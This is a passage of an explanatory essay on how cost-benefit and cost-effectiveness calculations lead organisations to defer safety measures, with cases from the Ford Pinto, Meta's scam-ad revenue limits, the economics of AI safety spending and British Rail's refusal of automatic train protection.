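# How cost-benefit calculations lead organisations to defer safety measures

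## How cost per unit of risk reduction is calculated, and why it is used

Organisations that run railways, refineries, airlines or nuclear plants, or that train artificial intelligence, can usually think of more safeguards than they are willing to adopt. A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe, and each one takes money, time or performance away from something else. A common way to choose among them is to compare what each costs with how much risk it removes. American regulators have relied on this kind of comparison for decades when writing rules that save lives, as The Regulatory Review's *The Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* describes, and companies do similar calculations for their own plants and products. The results help organisations decide which safeguards to adopt now, which to postpone and which never to adopt.

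### The arithmetic

The calculation starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens:

*expected loss = probability × loss*

A plant with a 5% chance of a $100m fire over the next ten years has an expected loss of $5m. The plant will lose either $100m or nothing, so the $5m is an average, roughly what an insurer covering a thousand such plants would have to collect from each to break even.

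A safeguard's benefit is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss:

*risk reduction = expected loss without the safeguard − expected loss with it*

A gas alarm does this by making a fire rarer, a sprinkler by making it less destructive. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the ratio that the rest of the method depends on:

*cost per unit of risk reduction = cost of the safeguard ÷ risk reduction*

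The unit varies with the harm. For damage to property, it is a dollar of expected loss avoided. For deaths, analysts count either deaths prevented or life-years, the extra years people live because they did not die early. In what economists call cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst compares safeguards by their cost per unit, without saying what a life is worth. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst also puts a money value on the benefit, subtracts the cost, and recommends whatever shows a net gain. Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes, of which 24 put a dollar value on lives and 11 gave only a cost per life saved.

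The usual money value is the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk:

*value of a statistical life = what each person would pay ÷ fall in each person's chance of dying*

Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. This figure reflects what people would pay to remove a small risk, not a sum for which any of them would agree to die. The economist Charles Jones gives about $10m as the figure American policymakers use. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he uses it to calculate that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head.

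### Two safeguards compared

Suppose a company is considering two safeguards. Safeguard A costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m incident from 5% to 3%. This reduces the expected loss by 2% of $100m, or $2m, which is twice the price of A. Safeguard B costs $4m and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10bn loss. This reduces the expected loss by $1m, which is less than the price of B, so the company buys only A.

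Now suppose that the chance of the $10bn loss is really 1 in 1,000. B's cost and effectiveness are unchanged, but it is now worth $10m, so the company should buy it. It is also a better bargain than A. B is worth more than its $4m cost whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 in 2,500.

| Safeguard | Cost | Fall in expected loss | Cost per $1 of expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $2m | $0.50 |
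| B, if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | $4m | $1m | $4.00 |
| B, if the chance is 1 in 2,000 | $4m | $5m | $0.80 |
| B, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 | $4m | $10m | $0.40 |

The result for B therefore depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate, because nobody has yet seen the accident it describes. The table also assumes that A and B guard against unrelated events. If the two safeguards overlapped, their separate benefits could not just be added together.

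### Cut-offs, budgets and waiting lists

There are two quite different ways to use the last column of that table, and people often slide between them.

One way to use cost per unit of risk reduction is to set a cut-off, the highest figure the decision-maker will accept, and adopt every measure below it. Total spending is then the combined cost of those measures. When costs and benefits are both in money, the natural cut-off is one dollar of cost per dollar of benefit. When the benefit is in lives, the cut-off can be the value of a statistical life. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, calculated a different cut-off from the idea that a sufficiently expensive rule can raise the death rate, because people made poorer by it spend less on their own health and safety. W. Kip Viscusi later wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Efficient Risk Regulations Do Not Increase Risks* (2020)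 that this can happen when costs are far out of line with benefits, for instance above $100m per expected life saved. That is about ten times the value of a statistical life, so a rule can fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin and still make people safer.

The other way is to fix a budget, rank the safeguards from the lowest ratio to the highest, and buy them in that order until the money runs out. The cut-off is then the ratio of the last safeguard the budget covers, rather than a figure someone chose. Suppose the company has a safety budget of $4m and the chance of the $10bn loss is 1 in 1,000. B ranks first, at 40 cents per dollar of loss avoided, and uses the whole budget, so the company doesn't buy A, even though A would return twice its cost. With no fixed budget and a cut-off of $1 per dollar of loss avoided, the company would have spent $5m and bought both.

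In that case A has been deferred, whereas B at 1 in 10,000 was rejected. An organisation rejects a safeguard when it judges that the safeguard costs more than it is worth, and a bigger budget would not change that judgement. Deferring a safeguard means accepting that it is worth having but leaving it for later. The cost of deferral can be calculated in the same way. If A's $2m of benefit comes evenly over ten years, each year of delay gives up $200,000 of protection and saves a year's interest on $1m, perhaps $50,000. Waiting makes sense only if the $1m does more good elsewhere in the meantime. That may well be true this year, and again next year, when new projects have joined the list. A safeguard can therefore pass every cost-benefit test and still go unfunded indefinitely, without anyone having decided against it.

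Ranking can also lead to a worse choice when safeguards are large and can't be bought in part. If the budget is still $4m but the chance of the big loss is 1 in 2,000, A now has the better ratio, so the company buys it first. That leaves $3m, which is not enough for B, and the company gets only $2m of risk reduction. Buying B instead would have given it $5m. The ranking gives the best possible result only when the company can buy part of a safeguard, or when each safeguard costs little compared with the budget. Neither is likely to be true of an expensive protection against a rare disaster.

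American negligence law has its own version of the cut-off. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that sank in New York harbour should bear part of the loss because the barge's attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. Two tugs at the scene had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if someone aboard had noticed the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, now called the Hand formula, the owner is liable if B is less than P times L, meaning that the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that an accident was likelier because crews were constantly moving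 barges in the haste of wartime, but that an attendant must be free to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

### Why ranking can save lives

The argument for calculating cost per unit of risk reduction is that budgets are limited whether or not anyone does the calculation. Money spent on a safeguard that prevents very little harm could have prevented more elsewhere, and the people it would have helped are no less real for being hard to identify. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, estimates that malaria nets avert the death of one young child for about $7,000. A regulator that values a statistical life at $10m may approve a rule that costs $10m for each death it prevents. At GiveWell's rate, the same money would avert about 1,400 deaths.

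The best-known evidence comes from a Harvard Center for Risk Analysis study, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995). Tengs and colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 measures used or considered in the United States, from vaccination to aircraft safety to limits on benzene. They defined cost-effectiveness as net cost per year of life saved, and revised the published estimates where possible to follow the same definitions. The results ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost over $10bn per life-year. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, but $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxic substances.

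With a spread that wide, moving a little money can, on paper, save many more years of life. Tammy Tengs, the study's lead author, gave examples in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per life-year, and a fifth of those newborns went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus refining plants, which Tengs listed as fully in place, cost $5.4m per life-year. If $45,000 a year were shifted from the plants to the screening, the children would gain 192 years of life in total and the workers would lose almost nothing.

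Tengs also compared ranking by cost per life-year with other rules that sound reasonable. She took ten measures on which the country was spending about $210m a year and asked how many life-years the same sum would save under each rule.

| How to spend the same $210m | Life-years saved per year |
|---|---|
| As the country was actually spending it | 7,645 |
| On the measures affecting the most people first | 8,999 |
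| On the measures saving the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| On the cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| On the lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

The last rule saves the most life-years, as it must when a buyer can fund part of a programme (here, 61% of the heart transplants needed). It saves 22% more than the actual pattern of spending, but less than 4% more than the second-best rule. Under all four rules, the buyer pays for advising every pregnant smoker to quit, which alone saves 6,568 life-years, so a good part of the gain comes from having any consistent rule.

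In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, the Harvard centre's director, published the larger exercise, which did the same for the 185 measures that had national figures for cost and effect. They asked experts how far each measure was already in use, and estimated that the whole set cost $21.4bn a year and saved 592,000 life-years. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures in the set would have saved about 1,230,000 life-years, a difference of roughly 60,000 lives a year. Tengs and Graham found the same pattern among the 139 government regulations in the data, which cost $4.11bn a year and saved 94,000 life-years, when the same money could have saved 211,000. Whether a measure was in use had no visible relation to how cost-effective it was.

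The NCPA report also shows how the size of a budget relates to the cut-off for cost per life-year. If the country spent the full $21.4bn, starting with the most cost-effective measures, the last one it funded would cost about $600,000 per life-year. Someone who valued a life-year at only $100,000 would stop at that cost, spend less, and still save more life-years than the actual spending did.

This reasoning assumes that money saved on one measure will be spent on another that reduces risk at lower cost. A phosphorus company excused from spending $45,000 on emission controls does not run a screening programme for newborns, and will probably keep the money. The assumption is much more plausible within one organisation that has a single safety budget, which is a reason to take the method more seriously for a railway or a chemical company than for a whole country.

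### The dispute over league tables

Tables that rank safety measures by cost per life saved have long been influential and controversial. In the earliest famous one, published in *A Review of the Record* (*Regulation*, 1986), John Morrall, an economist in the White House budget office, ranked 44 federal rules and concluded that about half cost too much for the lives they saved. In 1998 Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, checked each entry and found that the government had withdrawn or never adopted some of the worst-ranked rules. After she corrected for this and other problems, the number of rules that cost too much fell from 22 to 11. It fell to two when she also dropped Morrall's discount rate of 10% a year.

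Heinzerling's main charge against the Harvard work, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), is that Tengs and Graham reallocated money that nobody was spending. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only eleven of them into force. Tengs had stated that the study assumed zero use for just twenty measures in the whole set. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 of the 79 environmental measures that were never in force as at least partly in use, and treated their imaginary costs as money that could be spent on something better. Heinzerling also found duplicates, such as emission control at phosphorus plants, which appears five times. The 1995 list includes arsenic control at glass plants twice, once at $2.3m per life-year and once at $51m, because two analysts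 had disagreed about the measure.

Tengs replied the same year, in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, that companies might have adopted some controls voluntarily, as the experts she consulted had thought. Heinzerling has the stronger argument on this point. Her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) points out that Tengs still had not said which rules these were, how widely companies had supposedly adopted them, or why a firm would volunteer for a control costing millions of dollars per life saved.

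The agency never put more than half of the 139 regulations into force, but this probably weakens the estimate of 60,000 lives less than one would think. All 139 together accounted for $4.11bn of the $21.4bn. Even if none of that money was really spent, around four-fifths of the total would remain, and the ideal list would lose only its least productive purchases. The $4.11bn is a rough upper limit, because the costs are net of savings. The unenforced rules do much more to undermine the claim that better-chosen regulations would save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000, because that claim rests on the 139 regulations themselves.

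The political use of the number is even harder to defend. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", and offered the research as evidence that federal regulation needed reform. But more than half of the potential gain would have come from medicine, about 5% from toxin control, and under 2% from rearranging the EPA's own spending. Tengs testified that the papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA".

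Other objections concern what the ratio leaves out. Counting only life-years omits a pollution rule's benefits in preventing non-fatal illness and protecting rivers and wildlife. Tengs answered that medical and safety measures also have uncounted benefits. That is fair, but Heinzerling is right that the omission affects environmental rules more, since a helmet law, for example, does nothing for an ecosystem. She also objected that Tengs and Graham compared safeguards only with each other, and not with other uses of money such as farm subsidies or advertising. Any company that fixes its safety budget before ranking safeguards makes the same limited comparison, so its ranking can be perfectly efficient even if the budget is far too small.

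The sharpest disagreement was about discounting, the practice of reducing the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At the 5% rate that Tengs and Graham used, a year of life 42 years from now counts for about an eighth of a year today, which makes controls on substances that cause cancer decades later look less cost-effective. Tengs defended discounting with an argument that economists call the Keeler-Cretin paradox. Suppose that $1m can save one life this year or next, and that money in the bank earns 5%. Waiting a year would then save 1.05 lives. If future lives count in full, waiting is the better choice every year, so the money is never spent. If lives are discounted at the same 5%, the 1.05 lives saved next year count the same as one life saved now, and waiting has no advantage.

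Heinzerling called the argument specious. She wrote that the cost of saving lives also rises over time, and that installing a control decades from now cannot prevent the deaths that today's pollution will cause. The second point seems right, and it applies to any safeguard against a danger that is already present, but it does not show that the discount rate should be zero. John Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), had already accepted several of her criticisms of Morrall's table while arguing for a rate that is positive but below 10%. He thought that even her corrected count, in which a quarter of the rules failed, reflected poorly on regulation.

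Morrall was less conciliatory in *Saving Lives* (2003), where he answered that most of the specific criticism rested on "misrepresentations and mistakes". He extended the table to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found wide differences in cost per life saved. Rules aimed at accidents and heart disease cost less per life saved than rules aimed at cancer.

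## Whose losses are counted, and what a life is priced at

Morrall and Tengs counted a death the same way regardless of who had to pay for it. A company valuing a safeguard for itself may count only the losses it would have to pay for. The safeguard can then be worth its price to society but not to the company, even when everyone agrees on the danger and on what the safeguard costs.

### Private and social loss

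The social loss from an accident is all the harm it does, to anyone. The private loss is what the accident costs the company, mainly in damages, fines and lost sales. The private loss is sometimes larger than the social loss, because a customer who switches to a rival costs the company a sale but does society little harm, and because courts can add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. More often the private loss is smaller, because some victims never find out who harmed them, others settle cheaply, and the law caps many fines.

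Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. They can lose the money they invested, but the company's creditors and victims usually have no claim on shareholders' homes or savings. Once damages exceed what the company owns and what its insurers will pay, the rest of the loss stays with the victims or passes to taxpayers. Take safeguard B again, which costs $4m and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10bn loss. It is worth $10m to society. But if the company has $500m in assets and no insurance, $500m is the most it can lose, so B is worth only $500,000 to its owners. They would gain from buying B only if the chance of the disaster were above 1 in 125. The cap doesn't affect the case for preventing a $1m fire, which the company can pay for in full, but it weakens the case for preventing rare disasters, which is already hard to fit into a safety budget.

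### The Ford memo

Ford's memo on fuel fires is probably the most famous safety calculation in business. *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 investigation in the magazine Mother Jones, made the memo notorious, along with the Pinto, a small car Ford launched in 1970. The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. As most people remember the story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than an $11 improvement to each car, so it didn't change the tank.

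Two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering stricter limits on fuel leaks. They compared the cost of fitting a safeguard to 12.5m cars and light trucks with the harm it would prevent.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0m |
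| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06m |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47m |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5m** |
| **Cost of the safeguard** | 12.5m | $11 | **$137.5m** |

The cost is 2.8 times the benefit, so the safeguard fails. This result depends mostly on the price of a life. Ford took its figure from NHTSA, which in 1972 had put the cost of a road death at $200,725. About $173,000 of this was for lost output, and only $10,000 was for pain and suffering. The value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay to be safer, is much higher. Ford's safeguard would have broken even if a life had been priced at about $690,000. Prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973, so the $10m per life that American policymakers use now is equivalent to about $1.4m then. At that value, the benefit would have been around $265m, nearly twice the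 cost.

Mother Jones disputed two other inputs. Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center told the magazine that fires injure about ten people for each one they kill, whereas Ford had assumed one injury per death. If all those injuries were as serious as the ones Ford priced, the benefit would rise to $158m, more than the cost of the safeguard. The magazine also had a confidential Ford document that listed the price of a rubber bladder for the fuel tank as $5.08 a car. That lower price alone would not have changed the result, because the total cost would still have been $63.5m, more than Ford's estimate of the benefit.

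### What the memo was for

The law professor Gary Schwartz rebutted the popular account of the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary of his findings in WardsAuto, a trade publication, the memo dealt with American vehicles in general, and with rollovers rather than rear-end crashes. It did not cover what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. Ford wrote it for regulators, and priced a life because the regulators did. The memo also could not have been a basis for the Pinto's design, because production began in August 1970, before the memo was written. The table's figure of 12.5m vehicles should have made readers suspicious, since Ford was building only about half a million Pintos a year.

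The memo was therefore a calculation of social loss, although Ford used it to argue against a rule that would have cost the company money. A calculation of Ford's private loss would have needed different numbers. In the best-known Pinto lawsuit, the family of a woman who died received $559,680 in compensation and a badly burned boy received about $2.5m. If Ford had paid those amounts for each of the 180 deaths and 180 injuries in the table, the total would have been over $550m, four times the cost of the safeguard. Most victims receive far less, and many of the vehicles in the table were not Fords. Still, the comparison shows that the $200,000 was far from a forecast of what Ford would have to pay.

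### What Ford knew about the Pinto

The case against Ford does not depend on the memo. The lawsuit arose from a crash in May 1972, when a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns. Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, survived with severe burns over his whole body. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeal judge Tamura (1981) wrote that Ford had aimed to build a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The fuel tank failed in crash tests even at 21 miles per hour.

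Tamura also listed the safeguards Ford could have added, which ranged from $1.80 a car for cross-members to $9.95 for moving the tank above the axle and surrounding it with a barrier. A $15.30 package would have kept the tank safe if it was hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one that hit Gray's. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save the cost of the safeguards.

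Another Ford document in the case comes closer to the legend than the famous memo does. In April 1971, managers discussed a report on a proposed federal standard for fuel systems. The report recommended deferring the addition of a bladder or a protective "flak suit" to the fuel tanks, at $4 or $8 a car, until 1976, and estimated that the delay would save Ford $10.9m. The passage printed in the judgment counts the cost to Ford but doesn't estimate how many people might burn in the meantime. But the report covered many Ford models, and the saving came from cars built for 1974 and 1975, so it can't explain the tank in Gray's car either. The best evidence about the original design is Copp's testimony and the crash tests.

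Tamura's account needs some caution, because an appeal court must read conflicting evidence in favour of the side that won at trial. The accident statistics were more favourable to Ford. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper in business ethics, repeats Schwartz's figures, which give the Pinto 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. At that rate, two million Pintos would have had about 14 such accidents a year, which is very hard to reconcile with Mother Jones' estimate of at least 500 deaths by 1977. The Pinto did look worse in rear-end fires, with a death rate of 2.74 against 2.24 for comparable cars, though Schwartz warned that differences between the models distorted the comparison. The Pinto was probably about as safe as other small cars in most crashes, but more dangerous in the kind that killed Lilly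 Gray. In 1978 Ford agreed to recall an estimated 1.4m cars and fit, among other things, a plastic shield in front of the tank; the court had put the cost of a shield in that position at $2.35.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125m in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5m, and the appeal court upheld the smaller sum in 1981. The judge had excluded the famous memo, so the jury never saw it, but he let Copp testify that Ford weighed lives against savings.

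Tamura justified the punitive award by the gap between private and social loss. He wrote that a manufacturer might find it more profitable to pay compensation as a cost of doing business than to remove a defect. The maximum federal fine for a related series of offences was $800,000, or $1.60 a car when spread over a year's production of Pintos, which was less than the cheapest safeguard on the court's list. Even the $3.5m punitive award was only a third of what Ford expected to save by waiting until 1976, and about 0.36% of its profit that year. Ford had a net worth of $7.7bn and could easily pay, so limited liability played no part.

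### Why a company might not write the analysis down

Punitive damages bring a company's loss closer to society's, but they can also discourage companies from doing the analysis. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court ruled that a design can be defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and it listed the cost of a safer design among the factors a jury could consider. Manufacturers therefore had a legal reason to compare cost with risk. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that Schwartz thought many hesitated to do so because jurors found such comparisons unconscionable.

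In 1999 a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8bn in punitive damages on General Motors, partly, W. Kip Viscusi wrote, because the company had analysed the risks of fire and the cost of changing the design. Viscusi then tested whether such analyses make jurors more likely to punish a company. In the study, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a car accident. Some read that the company had done one of several kinds of risk analysis, and others that it had done none. People were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had analysed the trade-off. A sound analysis, of the sort that government agencies do, did not protect the company. If the company had used a higher value of life, as those agencies do, the penalty went up. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes the higher penalty to anchoring, in which people asked for a number start from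 one they have just seen.

The last result is the most perverse because a company that values a life at $5m will adopt safeguards that a company using $1m would refuse, and should have fewer accidents, but if it rejects a safeguard and somebody dies, the jury has a higher figure to start from. Viscusi also found, in *Punitive Damages* (2002), that mock jurors would not or could not follow model instructions meant to produce efficient awards.

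In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a law review comment on the first study, Robert MacCoun thought the finding unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. He wrote that Ford had decided against an $11 alteration to each car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis, although Schwartz had shown nine years earlier that the memo was about something else.

Mock jurors in a survey don't hear weeks of evidence or deliberate with other jurors, so the size of the effect in real courtrooms is uncertain. Judges also reduce awards. The Grimshaw judge cut the punitive damages by 97%, and another judge cut the General Motors award to around $1bn. These reductions probably help, since in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* Viscusi found that state judges were less prone to error than jurors, whose mistakes were worst for unlikely accidents with very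 large losses.

A company's lawyers, however, may not wait to see what a judge will do. Their obvious advice is to leave no document that a plaintiff can read aloud to a jury. The company will still have to decide which safeguards to buy, but nobody will be able to check its figures or ask whose losses they include. Jurors have good reason to be angry about an analysis that counts the company's savings and leaves out the people who may burn. But if they also punish careful analyses that count those people, they remove the main reason for a company to switch to them.

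### Scam advertising at Meta

Some companies still write these comparisons down. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing internal figures on fraudulent advertising from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that its users saw 15bn scam advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7bn a year. According to one document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1bn. According to another, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5bn every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. The comparison leaves out the money that users lost.

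In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost it more than 0.15% of total revenue, according to a document from February. That was about $135m, less than 4% of what the legally riskier scam advertisements alone brought in over six months. Because the limit was set as a share of revenue, it did not depend on the size of the fraud. Having some limit is defensible, because automated systems also block honest advertisers by mistake, and the revenue lost through those mistakes counted towards the 0.15%.

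Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He added that Meta had removed more than 134m scam ads in 2025 and that user reports of such ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents are more convincing than his denial that the figure was a hard limit. The manager in charge had told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails", and "guardrails" describes a limit better than a projection.

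The clearest evidence that private loss drove the decisions comes from Meta's handling of one safeguard, checking the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2bn, and that turning away advertisers would lose it up to 4.8% of its total revenue, or nearly $8bn on 2024 figures. It decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan then ordered full verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta rushed to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed everything the company earned there.

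In Meta's own tests, verification quickly cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, and staff recognised that the harm would move there along with the revenue. Because Taiwan's rule made Meta pay for fraud against people in Taiwan, Meta's calculation counted only their losses. Meta also calculated that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for its users' losses to scams could cost it up to $9.3bn. Such liability would make Meta bear those losses directly, without the regulator having to choose the safeguard.

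### Private and social loss in AI

Charles Jones counts losses to society as a whole in his estimate for AI. He values avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000 a person, which, spread over two decades, would justify spending about 5% of US output every year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. His fuller model also allows for spending that removes only part of the risk. From it he concludes that the country could justify spending at least 1% of output a year, around $300bn, on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning mainly the risk of human extinction. This holds even if the lives of future generations count for nothing. The result depends on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured. If it would remove very little, the right amount is much smaller.

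A company facing the same risk would get a different answer. Suppose that a developer worth $1tn could remove a 1% chance of extinction. The expected loss to its shareholders, counting only their investment, is $10bn. At Jones's value, the same risk reduction is worth about $34tn to the population of the United States, or 3,400 times as much, excluding the rest of the world. A safeguard costing $50bn would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would be worth far more than that to the public. The owners and staff would die too, and might be willing to pay for their own safety, but they are a tiny share of the people at risk.

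Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a different kind of gap between companies that do business with each other. In Tsoy's model, one provider trains a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies, each with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the language model. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the firm that deployed it bears the loss, through a damaged reputation or a penalty.

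The provider has some reason to make its model safer, because firms will pay more for a safer one, but it must share the gain with them. Suppose that $1m of extra training would save the firms $1.5m in accidents, and that the provider could recover half of that saving through higher fees. It would spend $1m to get $750,000 back, so it would not do the training, even though the provider and firms together would be $500,000 better off. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore spend less on safety than would be best either for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. Competition generally leads the firms using the model to spend more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm that cuts its accident costs also takes sales from its rivals.

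In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises spending, but a strict one lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results to leaving liability with the firms, because the provider and the firms bargain over the fee either way.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers common, less serious errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data. It assumes that somebody in the supply chain pays for each error. Its measure of what is best for the market includes only consumers' benefits and companies' profits, so harm to an outsider counts only if a company pays for it. Even by this measure, the provider may spend too little. A catastrophe could do far more harm than any company could pay for, so the provider's calculation would leave out more of the loss.

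## When a safeguard costs too much per life saved: British train protection

Because British Rail belonged to the state, it had less reason than Ford or Meta to leave other people's losses out of its calculations. When it considered a system to stop trains passing red signals, it included an official value for passengers' lives. For each death it prevented, the system would still have cost about seven times the most that British Rail would normally pay, and in 1995 the government decided not to fit it across the network. That decision was much less clearly a mistake than it seemed after two later crashes killed 38 people.

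### The refusal

Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises a train continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead. It could not have prevented the 1988 crash at Clapham Junction in London, where a wrongly installed signal showed green when it should have been red. But while the judge Anthony Hidden was investigating that crash, drivers' errors caused two more, which killed seven people in total. ATP would have prevented both, according to StrategicRisk, a trade magazine. Hidden recommended that British Rail fit ATP to much of the network within five years, and put the cost at £140m.

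British Rail tried automatic train protection (ATP) on two lines, the Great Western and the Chiltern, and found that it worked. But in 1994 it estimated that ATP for the whole network would have a net cost of about £759m over 20 years (Hansard, 5 November 1996). StrategicRisk reports that British Rail put the cost at £14m per death prevented. At the time, the railway accepted safeguards costing up to about £2m per death prevented, and road planners used a figure of about £700,000.

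Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced the refusal in a written answer (Hansard, 30 March 1995). He said the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that the costs "far outweigh the benefits". The Health and Safety Commission had advised him that other safeguards would probably save more lives for the money. Mawhinney accepted that ATP might be justified on parts of the network and promised work on cheaper devices, including one that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

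Cost per death was one obstacle to ATP, and privatisation was another. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) describes how the government's 1993 decision to privatise the railway had already postponed ATP before the government rejected it. British Rail's board told the chief railway inspector at the time that tight finances and uncertainty about the future were slowing the work.

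### What the law required

Railtrack, the company that took over the track, also had a legal argument. In 1995 its safety director told the chief inspector that the law gave no basis for making Railtrack provide ATP if this was not "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual reading comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death.

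The law required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to a case summary by CASCAIDr (2017), a legal-advice charity, an owner who failed to do so was liable unless he could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Unlike the Hand formula, this test can require an employer to take a precaution that costs more than the expected loss.

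Asquith didn't say how much more, but regulators later suggested multipliers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the 1974 Act, told the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant that an employer might have to spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. For the public, it suggested two to ten times, depending on the level of risk. The railway got a similar effect by raising the value it put on a life. Hansard for 24 July 2002 gives a figure of £3.46m, almost three times the standard value, for accidents with many deaths or risks close to intolerable. By then the HSE had stopped encouraging the higher figure, partly because of research into what people would pay for safety.

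Andrew Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, argues that the test is out of date. The miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. If a court measures the benefit by compensation that low, it makes sense to require employers to spend far more than the benefit. But the official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59m, about 60 times as much, and Evans sees no need to multiply it further. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

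That reply settles what the law is, but not whether it is sensible. Evans is probably right that applying a large multiplier to a modern value of life overstates what people would pay for safety. He is only guessing, though, that the judges had the widow's £984 in mind, since Asquith's test compares the cost with the risk and doesn't mention compensation. It is also reasonable to require a clear margin before a safety measure is rejected, because the employer does the calculation and saves money by rejecting it.

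On Evans's figures, ATP would have cost £482m and brought £57m of benefits, so the cost was 8.5 times the benefit. It would still have failed the test if the benefits had been multiplied by three. To pass, it would have needed a multiplier near the top of the range, which the HSE meant for the highest risks.

### The crashes

In September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. ATP would have prevented the crash. The express had it on board as part of the pilot scheme, but it was not in use. Great Western had also turned off the train's older warning system, which sounds an alarm in the cab, because of an unrepaired fault. Chris Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, reports that Great Western was having almost ten such faults a week.

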